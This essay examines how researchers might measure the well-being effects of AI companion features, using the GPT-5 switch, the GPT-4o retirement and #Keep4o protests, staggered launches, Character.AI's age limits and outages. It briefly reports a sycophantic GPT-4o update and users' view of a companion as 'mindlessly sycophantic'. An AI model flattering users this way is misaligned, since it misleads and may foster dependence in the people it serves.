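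When OpenAI switched ChatGPT to GPT-5, the chatbot's character changed but users' stored memories stayed in place. Some users still felt that they had lost someone, so memory alone evidently doesn't preserve a persona. Some users tried to preserve it themselves. In *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), people with AI partners described keeping documents about the companion's character, repeating "anchor" phrases after updates, and copying their records to a rival chatbot. One said that her companion made the same remarks on the new service, though "maybe a little less poetic". These efforts complicate any study of the update, because some users partly undid it.

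### ChatGPT moves to GPT-5

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025, and most users lost access to GPT-4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, after protests. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice.

Lee and colleagues used an interrupted time series to study r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. They gave each day's posts and comments an average score for how positive the words were, and fitted a model of this kind:

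score = a + b × day + c × (1 after the release, 0 before) + d × days since the release

Here *b* is the earlier trend, *c* is any sudden jump at the release, and *d* is the change in trend. The jump was small, and the trend reversed from a rise of 0.00017 a day to a fall of 0.00033 a day. Over 100 days, that fall would total only about 0.03 on a scale at least one point wide.

A gradual decline is weaker evidence than a sudden drop, because other causes had more time to intervene. In late September 2025, for example, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. The way the researchers collected posts may also have contributed to the decline. Between October and December, they downloaded up to 1,000 of the forum's highest-scoring posts and up to 1,000 of its newest. The newest posts would mostly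 date from after the release, so the earlier period may contain a larger share of high-scoring posts, such as engagement announcements, and the later period more everyday complaints. The researchers then added other posts by the same users, which may have reduced this imbalance without removing it.

Posts about model changes jumped immediately after the GPT-5 update. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5 probably caused the other shifts too, but the jump shows only that people noticed the update.

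### Who joined the protest

Two studies examined posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Some users objected mainly to losing the choice of model, and Lai argues that this turned private complaints into a campaign about rights. Forced replacement of a model may therefore cause anger that an optional replacement would not. A count of negative posts would not separate that anger from grief for the model.

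*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to sort 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 11% mentioned personalised support or a shared history, but users still had their stored memories, so this low figure doesn't show that memory matters less than character. The percentages are provisional because Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts.

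The posts came from few people. Lai's sample had 381 accounts and Wu's had 6,270, with an average of about ten posts each. Shortly before the retirement, The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. If that means 0.1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, or about 900,000 people, Wu's accounts would amount to less than 1% of them. Sampling by a hashtag that calls for the model's return also excludes anyone who was relieved to see it go. Some people in Lee and colleagues' study preferred GPT-5, including one who was glad that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

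People with an emotional bond seem to have been especially likely to complain. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that at least 406 of 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 in its first week (30.5%) involved emotional engagement. The paper cites an estimate by Chatterji and colleagues that such engagement makes up only 1.8% of ChatGPT use. Those users may have suffered most from the change, or they may just have been the most willing to write about it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which covers the first 48 hours, found that 78.4% of Japanese posts expressed attachment, compared with 38.2% of English ones. The product change was the same for both groups, so a single figure for the distress that GPT-5 caused would depend heavily on whose posts the researchers collected.

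Users also write posts for an audience. In August, OpenAI reversed its decision to remove GPT-4o after a public outcry. According to OpenAI (2026), the reversal followed feedback from some paying users who wanted more time to move their work and preferred the model's conversational style. The reversal gave users a reason to express their distress as forcefully as possible when OpenAI announced the final retirement in January. News reports about grieving users may also have encouraged others to describe their feelings in the same terms.

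Even a perfect measure of users' distress would not identify which feature they missed. Users called the newer models "cold" and "soulless", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which tested successive GPT models, rejects lost empathy as the explanation. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in its training, safety behaviour and much else, so the switch between them can't show which difference mattered.

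The restoration did create a possible comparison group, because from mid-August paying subscribers could use GPT-4o and free users could not. OpenAI could compare how the well-being of the two groups changed, classifying people by whether they were paying on 6 August, because the most attached free users may have subscribed to get the model back. The weakest assumption is that the well-being of paying and free users would otherwise have changed in parallel. The September switching of emotional conversations to another model would also make the difference between the groups less clear, since some subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o no longer got it in those conversations.

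When OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, business and education customers kept it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. These customers could serve as a comparison group for the seven weeks after other users lost access, but people who use a custom chatbot at work are a poor match for users who consider GPT-4o a romantic partner.

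### Losing a feature is different from having had it

Even if these studies had measured distress perfectly, they would have measured the harm of losing a feature, while most of the lawsuits concern the harm of having one. Distress after a loss doesn't show whether the thing lost was good for the person. Someone who gives up smoking feels worse for weeks, and so does someone whose best friend moves away.

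The invented scores below show the average well-being of the same people in four situations.

| Situation (invented scores) | If the feature is harmful | If the feature is helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Never had it | 70 | 60 |
| Has it | 60 | 70 |
| Has just lost it | 45 | 55 |
| A year after losing it | 70 | 60 |

In both columns, well-being drops by 15 points when the company removes the feature. A study that covers only the following month will get the same result whether the feature had been lowering well-being by 10 points or raising it by 10. A longer study could distinguish the two cases, because well-being later rises above its pre-removal level only if the feature had been lowering it. But much else changes in a year, and many users will have found another companion by then.

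It can be hard to tell why losing a chatbot hurts a particular user. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* describes a 45-year-old single mother who considers herself married to her ChatGPT companion and was working with a therapist to reduce her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. Losing GPT-4o might have hurt her because she was dependent on it, because it comforted her, or for both reasons.

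De Freitas makes a similar distinction in the interview with Boles, saying that attachment to an AI can bring real benefits but leaves people vulnerable to the company's decisions. On that view, the distress after an update is a separate harm, which the company can reduce by giving notice or letting people keep the old version. It would be a mistake to count this distress as part of the harm the feature did before its removal, or as proof of such harm.

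Removal doesn't always make people feel worse. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. They mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks and knew the break was temporary, so they had less to grieve for. An abrupt and apparently permanent change to a romantic companion differs in both respects.

Studying a feature's launch comes closer to answering the question about exposure. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* compares posts from before and after the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. Among posts about ChatGPT's positive effects, the share concerning mental health rose from 14% to 41%, while the share concerning productivity didn't change significantly. Among posts about daily use, the share containing personal and emotional disclosures rose from 16% to 28.8%. This suggests that people came to use ChatGPT more for emotional support, but GPT-4o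 may not be the reason, because ChatGPT also had better memory, new voice features and many new users in the later period. The matched comparison of Replika users by Yuan and colleagues also followed people as they started using a product, but those people chose when to start.

### When something else changes too

A before-and-after study can get the direction of an effect wrong. Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2026) report, in *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, a 54-day A/B test of a Google tool that designs app screens from written requests. With the new feature, the tool proposed several visual styles and picked one before writing any code. Partway through the test, Google replaced the underlying model for everyone.

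Among users without the feature, the server error rate fell from 1.303% before the new model to 0.328% after it. Among users with the feature, the later rate was about 0.38%. If Google had launched the feature and the model together, with no comparison group, the error rate would have fallen by about 71%, and observers might have credited the feature. Comparing users with and without the feature over the same period shows that it raised the error rate by 15.6%.

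The same thing happened on a smaller scale with thumbs-down ratings. Users with the feature after the upgrade gave 43% fewer of them than users without it before the upgrade. But after the upgrade, users with the feature gave only about 10% fewer than users without it, with a confidence interval from 34% fewer to 13% more. Zhang and colleagues point out that even the changes among users without the feature can't all be attributed to the new model, because the season and the mix of users also changed.

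Researchers who compare ChatGPT users' distress in July and August 2025 can't separate the effect of GPT-5 from other changes between those months, because they have no comparison group. If OpenAI had released GPT-5 in a few countries first, researchers could have used difference-in-differences, with users in the other countries as the comparison group.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) examines a staggered launch on the petition site Change.org. The site gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before giving it to users in Australia. Petitions in all four countries had followed similar trends for more than a year before the launch. During the eleven weeks, the tool added about 54 words to the typical petition, previously about 110 words long. It didn't make petitions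 more successful. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3.

The study measures the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. This is often the right effect to measure for a product feature, because a company decides what to offer but not how people use it. The main weakness is that Australia was the only comparison country. Australians voted in a national referendum on 14 October 2023, two weeks into the comparison, which could easily have affected petitions. Corpus and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, adding New Zealand and India as comparisons, and got consistent results.

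### Memory by region, age limits and outages

OpenAI also staggered the release of ChatGPT's expanded, cross-chat memory. It gave the feature to paying users in April 2025, but at first held it back in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. Researchers with access to OpenAI's records could compare how measures such as late-night use or signs of suicidal planning changed in the United States and Britain.

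The weakest assumption is that Americans and Britons would otherwise have changed in parallel. For example, the turmoil over tariffs may have made American users unusually anxious that month. Comparing paying users with free users could help test this, since free users didn't yet have the expanded memory in either country. If the gap between the two groups widened in the United States but not in Britain, national events would be a less likely explanation, unless they affected subscribers in particular.

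The sycophantic update to GPT-4o reached users two weeks after the memory expansion, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Both countries received the update, so difference-in-differences would remove its effect if it was equally harmful with and without the expanded memory. But memory can make a model more sycophantic, so the update may have done more harm in the United States. Researchers could estimate memory's effect using only the two weeks before the update, then check whether the gap between the countries grew while the update was live. A few days is far too short to measure dependence, but with millions of users it might be long enough to detect a change in what the chatbot wrote and how long people stayed.

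In late November 2025, after a few weeks of daily time limits, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Researchers could compare users just under and just over 18. The weakest assumption in this comparison is that the recorded ages are true, because the teenagers most attached to a character have the strongest reason to claim to be adults. If they are also the most distressed, their move into the adult group would make the ban look more beneficial than it was. Researchers could avoid this by using the ages people gave before the company announced the ban, but they would then underestimate the ban's effect, because some of the "banned" teenagers would still be chatting.

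Turning 18 also changes other things, such as schooling and which mental health services a person can use. Researchers could subtract the difference between 17- and 18-year-olds in earlier years, when both could use the app. Existing users under 18 would be losing access, so their reactions would raise the same problem as Replika's update. Teenagers who had never used Character.AI would be more informative, since those over 18 could start and those under 18 could not. Health records could cover them, but the effect would be heavily diluted by people who never took up the app. If 5% of 18-year-olds took it up and it raised their rate of psychiatric emergencies by 10%, the rate for the whole age group would rise by only 0.5%.

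Outages are the closest to random, because an individual user's mood has almost no influence on when a company's servers fail. Researchers could compare calls to crisis lines during an outage with calls at the same hour in other weeks. They would have to assume that nothing else caused both the outage and the calls, which is doubtful if a major news event overloaded the servers and also prompted people to call. A rise in calls would also be hard to interpret. Dependent users might be panicking, or the chatbot might have been helping people who now had nobody to talk to. People might also be telling a trained volunteer what they would otherwise have told the chatbot, which could be an improvement.

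An ordinary outage removes the whole product, so it provides little evidence about any one feature. A fault that disabled only the memory feature would be more useful, especially if it affected some servers and spared others, because it would divide users almost at random. The company would need to have recorded who was affected and asked both groups about their well-being.
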